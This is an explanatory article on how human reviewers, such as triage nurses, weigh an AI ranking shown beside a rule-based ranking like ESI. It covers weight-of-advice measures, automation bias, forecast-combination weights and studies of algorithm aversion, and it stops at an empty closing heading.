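# How reviewers weigh an AI ranking shown beside a rule-based one

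## The review task and the terms used to study it

Triage means deciding which cases get attention first, or at all, when there is not time for every case. Emergency departments triage patients, security teams triage alerts and software flaws, and supply planners triage products that look likely to run out. The reviewer, the person who makes the final decision, often works from a computer-generated ranking. Sometimes the reviewer has two rankings, an AI ranking from a model that learned from past data and a rule-based ranking from fixed, published rules.

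Suppose a triage nurse starts an evening shift with fourteen people in the waiting room. The left side of the screen lists them by urgency level under the hospital's triage rules, and by arrival time within each level. The right side shows the AI ranking, which sorts the same people by a model's estimate of how likely each one is to need intensive care. Most patients have similar positions on both lists, but an 84-year-old woman who came in feeling weak, with normal vital signs, is second on the right and ninth on the left, behind four level-2 patients and four level-3 patients who arrived before her. The nurse has perhaps a minute to decide where she goes, and will not find out that evening which list was right.

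### Rule-based baselines and learned models

A rule-based baseline is an ordering produced by fixed, published rules, so the same inputs always give the same result. In the US, 94% of emergency departments use the rules of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). ESI sorts patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

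The version in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) is short enough to follow by hand. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention is level 1. A patient who could deteriorate rapidly, is confused or lethargic, or is in severe pain is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many different resources the visit will take, counting all lab work together as one, each scan as one, and a procedure under sedation as two. Patients who need no resources are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. If a patient is level 3, the nurse then checks for high-risk vital signs, which can justify moving the patient up to level 2.

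The woman in the example will probably need blood tests and an ECG, so she is at level 3. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) draws on about 180,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, 54.9% of which were at level 3. ESI therefore leaves many patients tied, and a department needs something else, such as arrival time, to order patients within a level. Because ESI doesn't set that order, the AI ranking could have moved the woman to fifth, at the head of the level-3 patients, without contradicting it. The ranking does contradict ESI by putting her second, ahead of people at level 2.

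ESI is also less mechanical than the word "rule" suggests, because its inputs are the nurse's judgments. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which staff assigned the correct level only 59% of the time, and reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to pick a level based on the free beds rather than the patient's condition. Other errors come from the rules themselves. Nguyen, in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, found that ESI levels ranked the risk of critical outcomes less well at age 80 and over than at 18 to 64, and that older patients at levels 1 to 3 had a higher risk than younger adults at the same levels. The difference in ranking was smaller among patients who arrived the same way. For an 84-year-old at level 3, these findings are some reason to take the AI ranking seriously, though they don't settle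 her case.

Security teams have a purer example in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns a description of a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst picks from short menus to describe whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a click from the victim, and how badly it would damage the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Each choice has a published number, so anyone can recompute the score. A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, with no login or click and with severe damage on all three counts, scores 9.8. But the base score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the affected machine matters to its owner, so a 9.8 on an isolated test server can rank above a 7.5 that criminals are currently exploiting.

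A simple statistical forecast is even easier to understand. For example, a moving average predicts that next Monday's sales will equal the mean of the last few Mondays. If those were 30, 34, 28 and 36, the forecast is 32. A planner who has time to check only 20 of 400 products can sort them by forecast sales minus stock in hand. The forecast's errors are also easy to foresee, because it lags behind trends and doesn't account for upcoming promotions.

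A learned model is harder to inspect. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, billions of them in a language model, until the outputs fit past cases, and no published rule puts the woman second. The order can change when the vendor retrains the model, and a language model can give different answers to the same case on two runs. Rules change too, but the changes are published. The fifth edition of the ESI handbook dropped two questions from the test for level 2 and explains why in its preface.

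A learned model's errors are also harder to list in advance, so researchers tend to find them by testing. For example, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* reports that language models fixate on the chief complaint, the main problem that brought the patient in, and fail to take in the evidence that follows.

The learned model may still be as accurate as the rules. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI language model, and two experienced emergency nurses assigned ESI levels to the same 50 cases. GPT-5.2 matched the reference level in 72% of them. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises larger errors more heavily, was 0.90, against 0.83 and 0.84 for the nurses. Fifty cases with generated dialogues are weak evidence about real emergency departments,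 but they are enough to rule out the assumption that people applying the published rules must produce the safer list.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of what psychologists know about how people use advice comes from a design known as the judge-advisor experiment. It runs in three steps:

1. The participant (the "judge") studies a problem and gives a first answer.
2. The participant sees advice, which is an answer from another person, a group or an algorithm.
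3. The participant gives a final answer, and is free to keep the first one.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a typical study in which undergraduates estimated the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, saw someone else's estimate, and answered again for a small bonus. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies and found this pattern throughout the laboratory work, with students or laypeople making decisions within minutes after receiving advice from anonymous advisors, whether or not anyone had asked for it. A triage nurse has training, a patient in view and a professional licence to lose, so the laboratory results apply to triage nurses only by inference.

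The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

Suppose the nurse, before seeing the AI's figure, puts the woman's chance of needing intensive care at 10%. The model's estimate is 50%, and the nurse settles on 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 0.25, so the nurse has moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. Staying at 10% would give 0, moving halfway to 30% would give 0.5, and adopting 50% would give 1. Values can also fall outside that range. A final answer of 60% overshoots the advice and gives 1.25, while 5% moves away from it and gives −0.125. Løhre and Halkjelsvik estimate that such cases make up perhaps less than 5%.

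The same calculation works for places in a queue. If a nurse would have put the woman eighth, sees her second in the AI ranking and finally puts her sixth, the nurse's weight on the AI ranking is (6 − 8) ÷ (2 − 8), or 0.33. Places are an awkward unit, though, because moving someone from third to first can matter far more than moving someone from thirteenth to eleventh. Laboratory studies mostly use numerical estimates instead.

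If the first answer equals the advice, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are merely close, even a small change to the answer can produce a very large weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore leaves out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast. It sets any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

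Averages also hide what individuals do. According to Kämmer and colleagues, people move about a third of the way to the advice on average, but few of them may have moved by that much. Weights often cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1 because many people keep their own answer, move halfway to the advice or adopt it completely. The average also depends on whether it includes people who keep their own answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the mean weight was 0.51 among participants who revised their choice and 0.41 once the researchers included the 77 who had not.

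A person making a yes-or-no decision can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers need other measures of reliance. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) read a person's profile, predicted one of two outcomes, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated again. The change between the two rounds shows how much they relied on the AI.

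All of these measures require a first answer, given before the person sees the advice. The nurse's screen shows the AI ranking from the start, so there is no first answer to subtract.

### Names for too little and too much

Discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy justifies, and over-weighting means giving it more. Telling them apart requires knowing how accurate the advice is, which the weight of advice does not measure. If the nurse and the model are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, a weight of about 0.5 is usually best, so the nurse's 0.25 is discounting. If the model's estimates are close to random, the same 0.25 is over-weighting.

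Research on AI more often uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, and applies them case by case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Even a reviewer who gives an AI the weight it deserves will still sometimes accept incorrect advice, and each instance counts as over-reliance under this definition.

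Reliance is also a behavior rather than a feeling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate it from trust for this reason, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A nurse can distrust the AI ranking but follow it because the waiting room is full, and a survey of the nurse's trust would not detect this reliance.

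Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A nurse makes the first error by moving the woman up the list when the woman's chart shows that the model used another patient's blood test, and the second by never looking at the man in thirteenth place, whose lips are turning blue. The second error deserves particular attention in triage because people use a ranking to decide which patients they don't need to look at yet.

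Anchoring is a broader term. It means that a person's judgment shifts toward a value or an order they saw beforehand, even if it didn't come from a machine and they don't particularly trust its source.

People show algorithm aversion when they take advice more readily from a person than from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation when they give the algorithm more weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite experiments that found each. Both terms describe a preference between sources, not whether the advice got the weight it deserved. A nurse who gives a colleague's estimate a weight of 0.3 and an identical estimate from an algorithm 0.4 shows appreciation, but if the algorithm deserved 0.6, the nurse is also discounting it. Ibrahim and colleagues use "algorithm aversion" more loosely, for people who ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether.

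### Why the reviewer's independence matters

A hospital that has a nurse review the AI ranking does so partly to catch its mistakes. If the AI ranks 5 of every 100 urgent patients too low, a nurse who always accepts its order will leave the same 5 waiting, and the hospital will be paying for a review that catches none of these errors. A nurse who makes just as many mistakes, but on different patients, could catch most of the 5. Averaging works on the same statistical principle, since combining two imperfect estimates reduces error most when their errors are independent.

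A judgment is independent here if its errors are not caused by the ranking it is meant to check. An independent judgment can still agree with the ranking. It can also be wrong in the same way as the ranking, for example when a nurse and a model both use the same mistyped heart rate.

A reviewer's independence is hard to observe. If a nurse's final order matches the AI ranking all night, the nurse may have examined every patient and reached the same conclusions, or may have just clicked "accept" fourteen times, and the log would look the same either way. Raees and Papangelis object to studies that measure reliance by agreement with the AI, because agreement alone does not show how the advice influenced the person.

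One way to keep the human opinion separate is to have the person and the AI answer independently, and to bring in another person when they differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this with the ordinary arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer before deciding. Which does better depends on how accurate the person and the AI are and how well the person can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

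European law recognises the problem but requires something weaker than independence. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes emergency healthcare patient triage but not queues of security alerts. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to override the system, and its provider must enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. But a nurse can be aware of automation bias and still not have formed an opinion before seeing the AI ranking. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and even then with some exceptions. According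 to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act also focuses on providers in a way that does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

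## Measuring the weight each ranking gets and the weight it deserves

The weight of advice covers one person and one piece of advice. A nurse with two rankings on the screen can move toward either of them, toward both or toward neither, so the formula needs a separate weight for each input:

**final answer = (w₀ × own first answer) + (wA × AI) + (wB × baseline)**

The three weights add up to 1. When wB is 0, wA is the ordinary weight of advice.

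The equation works on numbers, so suppose the hospital shows the past rate of intensive care for each ESI level next to the rule-based list. The 84-year-old woman is at level 3, where the rate is 5%. The nurse's first answer for her is 10%, the AI's estimate is 50%, and the nurse settles on 20%. That could mean a weight of 0.25 on the AI, none on the baseline and 0.75 on the nurse's own answer. It could also mean 0.3 on the AI, 0.4 on the baseline and 0.3 on the nurse's own answer, because 15 + 2 + 3 is also 20. A second case can distinguish between these two sets of weights. For a man at level 2, the nurse first says 10%, the AI's estimate is 30% and the past rate is 20%. The first set of weights predicts a final answer of 15%, and the second predicts 20%.

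Real people are less consistent than this, so researchers collect many cases and find the weights that fit best overall, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* does this for rounds in which participants saw two AI forecasts, and finds that they gave some weight to all three inputs. The fit pools everyone's rounds and allows no weight below zero. To see how far off the estimates might be, the researchers repeated the fit on 20,000 random resamples of their 69 participants.

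A pooled fit and an average of individual weights can give different results. In the same experiment's single-source rounds, the pooled weight was 0.65 for a city's own AI system and 0.55 for a human expert. Averaging each person's weight of advice reversed the order, giving 0.38 for the AI system and 0.44 for the expert. One reason is that a pooled fit gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. The uncertainty ranges of the pooled weights overlap so much that neither order is strong evidence of which source people preferred. Weights from different studies can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

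Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, recommend regression over the usual ratio because the ratio causes several measurement problems. Their models let the weight vary from person to person and from task to task. In an earlier poster, Rebholz (2023) applies the method to three pieces of advice at once and gives the person's own judgment the remaining weight.

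No method can separate the two weights if the rankings nearly agree. Suppose the AI's estimate is 50%, the baseline's is 48% and the nurse starts at 10%. Putting half the weight on the AI leads to 30%, and putting half on the baseline leads to 29%. A nurse who rounds to the nearest 5 will say 30% either way. We can then tell that the two sources together got about half the weight, but not how much each got. A few cases in which the rankings are far apart help much more than extra cases like this one.

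The nurse's first answer can also be hard to separate from the baseline, because the nurse was trained in ESI. wB then measures only the extra effect of seeing the rule-based list, and understates how much the rules shaped the final answer.

### Counting pairs when there is only an order

Reviewers often see only the two rankings, without numerical estimates that could be averaged. An analyst can still compare the rankings by checking, for each pair of patients, whether both lists rank the same patient higher. Fourteen patients make 91 pairs. The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that the two lists put in opposite order.

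If the other thirteen patients are in the same order on both lists, the AI ranking and the baseline differ on only seven pairs. Each pair consists of the woman and one of the seven people she passes in moving from ninth place in the baseline to second in the AI ranking. The nurse finally puts her sixth, ahead of three of the seven, so the final order matches the AI ranking on three of these pairs and the baseline on four.

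Without any help, the nurse would have put the patient eighth, already ahead of one of the seven. The nurse disagreed with the AI ranking on the other six pairs and changed two of them. Two out of six is 0.33, the same as the weight of advice calculated from the patient's places in the queue.

An auditor who saw only "three out of seven" would miss which pairs those three were. Of the seven people, three are at level 2 and four are at level 3, and the three she ends up ahead of are all at level 3. So the nurse followed ESI on every pair where the AI ranking contradicts it, and followed the AI ranking only on pairs that ESI leaves open.

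The 84 undisputed pairs can also show whether the nurse used information from outside the lists. Suppose the man with blue lips is thirteenth on both lists and the nurse moves him to first. That reverses 12 pairs on which the lists agree, so the nurse must have used something else, most likely his appearance.

The seven disputed pairs all involve the same patient, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. Counting pairs, like counting places, also gives the bottom of the queue the same weight as the top. If only one bed is free, an auditor may want to count only the pairs that affect who gets it.

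In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) extend the weight of advice to whole rankings. They had 240 people with investment experience rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with a chatbot that defended a ranking they had assigned it, and rank the stocks again. The distance between two rankings is the total number of places the stocks are out of position. A participant's score is their movement toward the AI's ranking divided by their starting distance from it. For example, if the AI's ranking is A, B, C, a participant who starts with B, A, C is at a distance of 2 and scores 1 if they adopt the AI's ranking. Like the weight of advice, the score is undefined when someone already agrees with the advice at the start, as 35 participants did.

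The same experiment is a reason to compare rankings rather than ask people about the AI. When the chatbot tailored its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, the share of participants who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants also reported feeling more influenced, but Rahman and colleagues detected no change in how correct or trustworthy participants thought the AI was.

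### Agreement with the AI is not influence

Suppose a nurse and an AI each sort the same 100 patients into urgent and not urgent. Each sorts 80 of them correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Even if the nurse never sees the AI's output, they will give the same answer for about 68 patients (64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong). An agreement rate of 68% is therefore not evidence that the AI influenced the nurse.

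Now the nurse sees the AI's answers and switches to them in 16 of the 32 cases where the two disagreed. Agreement rises to 84%, but the AI's influence is only those 16 switches, which can't be counted without a record of the nurse's first answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the person and the AI already agreed, such as the other 68 here, can't show reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design that records a first decision.

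Even the number of switches doesn't measure how well a nurse chose when to switch. The AI is right in 16 of the 32 disagreements, and the nurse is right in the other 16. A nurse who switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the cases where it is right and 4 of the cases where it is wrong gets 88 correct answers. A nurse who switches in 8 of each gets 80, the same as working alone. Both nurses switch in half of the disagreements and agree with the AI 84% of the time.

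Researchers can tell them apart by reporting two rates, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) does. One is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and they are wrong. The other is how often the person keeps their own answer when the AI is wrong and they are right. The first nurse scores 75% on both, and the second scores 50%.

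### The weight each source deserves

An auditor needs to know the best weight before calling a reviewer's weight too low or too high. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark the performance a person could reach by optimally combining their own prediction with the AI's. Forecasters calculate the optimal combination with a standard method that Bates and Granger published for pairs of forecasts in 1969.

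Sales forecasts make a better example than triage because the planner soon learns what the right answer was. Suppose over many weeks the errors have had a spread (standard deviation) of 10 units for the AI's forecasts, 15 for a moving average, and 12 for the planner's own first forecasts. Assume each source's errors average zero. If one source's forecasts are regularly too low, the planner should correct for that first.

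The error of a weighted average is the weighted average of the errors. If the planner's errors are unrelated to the other two, its variance, the square of its spread, is

**variance = 100wA² + 225wB² + 144w₀² + 2 × wA × wB × c**

where c, the covariance, is the correlation between the AI's and the baseline's errors times 10 times 15. The best weights are the ones that add up to 1 and make this variance as small as possible.

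If the correlation is zero, the last term disappears. The variance is then lowest when 100wA, 225wB and 144w₀ are equal, because otherwise moving a little weight from one source to another would reduce it. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by that source's variance. That gives 0.0100, 0.0044 and 0.0069, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.47 for the AI, 0.21 for the baseline and 0.32 for the planner. The combined forecast has an error spread of 6.8, compared with 10 for the AI alone.

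But the AI probably learned from the same sales history that the moving average uses, and both may miss a promotion that the planner knows about. If their errors correlate at 0.6, c is 90. The weights must then make 100wA + 90wB for the AI, 90wA + 225wB for the baseline, and 144w₀ for the planner equal. The first two are equal when wA is 13.5 times wB, and the third then makes w₀ 10 times wB. The weights are about 0.55 for the AI, 0.04 for the baseline and 0.41 for the planner.

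So the baseline loses nearly all its weight even though it is no less accurate. The AI's forecast already includes most of the useful information in the baseline, so when the two agree, the planner has little more than one piece of evidence. At a correlation of 0.67, the baseline's best weight is zero. Above that, the weight is negative, so the best forecast is farther from the baseline than the AI's forecast is.

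The same method works for any number of sources. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula. An analyst inverts the table of error variances and covariances, adds up each row of the result, and divides each row's sum by the total of all the rows. Chan and Pauwels (2023) show that minimising the average absolute error instead of the squared error leads to the same weights for a wide class of error distributions, as long as the weights add up to 1.

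The table shows the error spread for several sets of weights, with the planner's errors independent throughout.

| Weights on AI, baseline and planner | AI and baseline errors uncorrelated | AI and baseline errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (AI alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.59, 0, 0.41 (best without the baseline) | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| One third each | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
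| 0.55, 0.04, 0.41 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

Adding the baseline cuts the spread from 7.7 to 6.8 if the errors are uncorrelated, but makes almost no difference if their correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, a planner who uses the weights for uncorrelated errors would do better without the baseline. Whether a second ranking is worth showing therefore depends on how often the two are wrong together, as well as how accurate each one is.

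### What lost independence costs

So far the planner's errors have been independent of the AI's. If the planner reads the AI forecast first and their errors then correlate at 0.5, the best weights without the baseline are 0.68 on the AI and 0.32 on the planner. The combined error spread is 9.3, compared with 7.7 for independent errors and 10 for the AI alone. Adding the planner therefore reduces the spread by 0.7 units instead of 2.3, even though the planner's own error spread is still 12. At a correlation of 0.83, adding the planner would not reduce the combined spread at all.

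Assuming that the spread stays at 12 is pessimistic, because someone who drifts toward a fairly accurate AI usually becomes more accurate too. If the planner made an independent forecast and then moved 41% of the way to the AI's, the errors in the two forecasts would correlate at 0.5, but the planner's error spread would drop to 8.2. Nothing would be lost, because the planner's own information would still be in the answer.

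Information is lost when seeing the AI forecast changes what the planner does. A planner who doesn't check the promotions calendar because the AI's number looks reasonable has no information of their own to add, and no choice of weights can recover what the calendar would have shown. The same is true of a nurse who doesn't look at the man ranked thirteenth.

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) shows in a mathematical model that a person who anchors on the order of an algorithm's shortlist before picking from it is less likely to pick the best item than the algorithm is on its own.

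### When rough weights are good enough

A planner rarely knows these error spreads and has to guess who is more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out what happens when that guess is wrong. They compare three strategies for a person with one advisor: weighting the two estimates by how accurate each seems, averaging them equally, and choosing whichever seems better. Their analysis is theoretical and assumes independent errors that average zero.

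If the person knows the true difference in accuracy, weighting is never worse than the other two strategies. If not, their formulas imply that the strategy whose weight is closest to the best weight does best. For the AI and the planner, the best weight on the AI is 0.59, so an equal average is off by only 0.09. Weighting beats the average only if the planner gives the AI a weight between 0.50 and 0.68. Even the best weight would only cut the error spread from 7.8 to 7.7, so this planner may as well take the average.

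Weighting becomes safer as the difference in accuracy grows. In Bednarik and Schultze's example, the person's error is 50% larger than the advisor's, and weighting beats averaging even if the person misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction. If the spreads are 15 for the person and 10 for the advisor, for instance, the best weight on the advisor is 0.69. Misjudging the ratio of the variances by 50% gives a weight of 0.60 or 0.82, and both are closer to 0.69 than the 0.5 of an equal average.

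Choosing one source is usually the weakest strategy. A planner who correctly picks the AI has an error spread of 10, compared with 7.8 for averaging. Picking the better source beats averaging only when the other source's error variance is more than three times as large, or its spread more than about 1.7 times as large. Choosing beats weighting only when the difference is large and the person knows which source is better but badly underestimates by how much. Suppose the AI's error spread is 10 and the reviewer's is 40. A reviewer who thinks the AI is slightly better and gives it a weight of 0.55 ends up with a spread of about 19, compared with 10 for adopting the AI's answer.

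A second ranking gives the reviewer more to guess, including how much the two rankings' errors overlap. Professional forecasters have trouble with this even with years of data. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are hard to beat, although carefully estimated weights should do better in theory. One reason, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), is that estimated weights can vary so much that they are often further from the true best weights than equal weights are. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes estimated optimal weights as performing poorly.

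Another reason is that there may be little to gain. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, shows that if all the forecasts share a large error, the best weights may be far from equal and still barely beat a simple average. If the planner's forecasts also shared an error with a spread of 20, perhaps from weather that nobody foresaw, the best weights would still be 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, but the combined spread would be 21.1, compared with 21.3 for equal weights.

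A gap between the actual and the best weight may matter little. If the planner gives the AI 0.35 instead of 0.47 and adds the difference to the weight on their own forecast, that is discounting by definition, but it raises the error spread only from 6.8 to 7.1. Ignoring both of the other forecasts would raise it to 12.

### Missed cases and false alarms

For most triage decisions, the nurse should weight the two lists to get the most accurate estimate of a patient's urgency, without favoring whichever list ranks the patient higher. Leaving an urgent patient in the waiting room is usually far worse than examining someone who turns out to be fine, but the nurse should account for that afterwards, when deciding how high an estimate has to be before acting on it.

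Call the patient's chance of being urgent q, the cost of a missed case M and the cost of a false alarm F. Waiting has an expected cost of q × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Acting is cheaper when

**q > F ÷ (F + M)**

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The nurse's final estimate for the woman was 20%, so the nurse should act at the 5% threshold but not at the 25% one, even though the estimate and the weights behind it are the same.

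A nurse who instead used the highest of the three figures for every patient would put the woman at 50%. The top of the queue would then fill with patients for whom one source's figure was much too high, pushing back people with fairly high figures from all three. Lowering the threshold lets in more patients without changing their order.

When the department can see only a fixed number of patients, the threshold falls at the last patient in the queue it can see, and the costs determine how many staff it should call in to see patients further down. If a delay would harm some patients much more than others, the nurse should multiply each patient's chance by that harm. This changes the order of the queue, but it is no reason to change the weights used to calculate the chances.

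The weight a forecast deserves is harder to separate from the cost of its errors when the forecast is a quantity. If running out of stock costs more than having some left over, a planner should order more than the forecast. *Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* shows that the best weights themselves can also change considerably when the costs are lopsided and the errors are skewed. A moving average that is usually close but falls far short in every promotion could deserve less weight when running out is more expensive.

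## Why some experiments find discounting and others find deference

Experiments on advice suggest two opposite risks in showing a hospital's nurses an AI ranking. In judge-advisor experiments, people usually move less than halfway from their own first answer toward the advice, even when it is good, which suggests that nurses will underuse the AI. When people check an answer a machine has already given, they often leave its mistakes in place, which suggests that nurses will copy the AI's ranking.

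### Discounting in judge-advisor experiments

A meta-analysis of 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, found that people moved their judgments 39% of the way to the advice on average. The researchers' description of the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice. Age, gender and national culture did not predict how far people moved.

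A neutral advisor who is as accurate as the participant deserves about 50% of the weight, so 37% is discounting. The 48% for better advisors is probably discounting too, because an advisor who really is better deserves more than half. The 32% for poor advisors could be too much. Participants hardly distinguished poor advisors from ones they knew nothing about, perhaps because people care more about avoiding harm from bad advice than about benefiting from good advice.

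The true average weight people give to advice may be lower than 39%. Statistical tests suggested that studies finding low weights are missing from the literature, and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero rather than as a negative weight. Fewer than 6% of the studies tested several pieces of advice at once, so the average mainly describes people with a single advisor.

One explanation for discounting is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons for the advisor's. If so, people with weaker reasons should take more advice, and the results fit this. With neutral advisors, participants moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as a stock forecast. Predicting whether a patient will need intensive care is more like forecasting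 a stock, so 39% may understate how far a triage nurse would move. Another explanation is overconfidence, since people tend to rate their own judgment above other people's.

The average also combines people who behave very differently. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies with a two-step model. The person first decides whether to keep their own answer, adopt the advice or compromise, and only if they compromise do they decide how far to move. Compromise was the most common choice overall, and complete adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people kept their own answer more often than they compromised.

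The same average weight can result from different individual responses. Suppose 100 nurses each put the 84-year-old woman's chance of needing intensive care at 10%, then see the AI's estimate of 50%. If every nurse moves 39% of the way, they all end up at about 26%. But the average weight is also 0.39 if 31 nurses stay at 10%, 60 move halfway to 30%, and 9 adopt the AI's 50%. If the threshold for acting is 25%, all 100 nurses act in the first case, but 31 leave her waiting in the second.

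The mean is also a poor guide to whether training has worked. It could rise because some of the 31 started taking the AI's estimate into account, or because more nurses adopted it outright. The second change would leave fewer nurses able to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Differences between the experiments in two well-known papers explain most of the apparent conflict in their findings on whether people accept advice from algorithms.

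Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Three of the four groups began with 15 practice students. After each one they saw the student's true result, along with their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast, or both. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students.

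Across their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They count any evidence-based formula or rule as an algorithm, so this loss of confidence could affect a rule-based baseline as well as an AI ranking.

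Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds from either an algorithm or other people, and guessed again. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the other people. The algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive. The team asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected the opposite.

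People's choices also depended on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues used a task from Dietvorst and colleagues in which people estimated how a US state ranked for airline passengers. Before making any estimate, 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on the algorithm rather than on another participant. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% chose the algorithm. The two papers' results are consistent for people who have not yet seen any errors, because the control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier experiments either preferred the model or had no clear preference.

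People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still discount it heavily. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates, and told others that it came from one of those people, picked at random. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. But an average of 314 estimates should get a weight of nearly 1, and a single person's estimate about 0.5, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

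Expertise reduced the weight people gave to all advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the EU by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, and the two groups differed in more than expertise (for instance, 67 of the 70 professionals were men). The study is stronger evidence that experts resist advice than that resisting it usually makes their forecasts less accurate.

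Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether task difficulty changes people's preference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a crowd. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in total, participants counted the people in a photograph, saw advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people, and counted again. In the first experiment, hard photographs raised the weight participants gave to the crowd's advice by about 13 percentage points and to the algorithm's by about 17. Difficulty therefore made people rely more on both sources, and the extra effect for the algorithm was small.

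In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 11 points less weight if it came from the crowd and more than 14 points less if it came from the algorithm. The larger drop for the algorithm is a milder version of the pattern in *Algorithm Aversion*. However, participants could see the photograph, which made a doubled count easy to doubt, and a nurse has no such check on an estimate of 50% for intensive care.

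### Deference to an answer already on the screen

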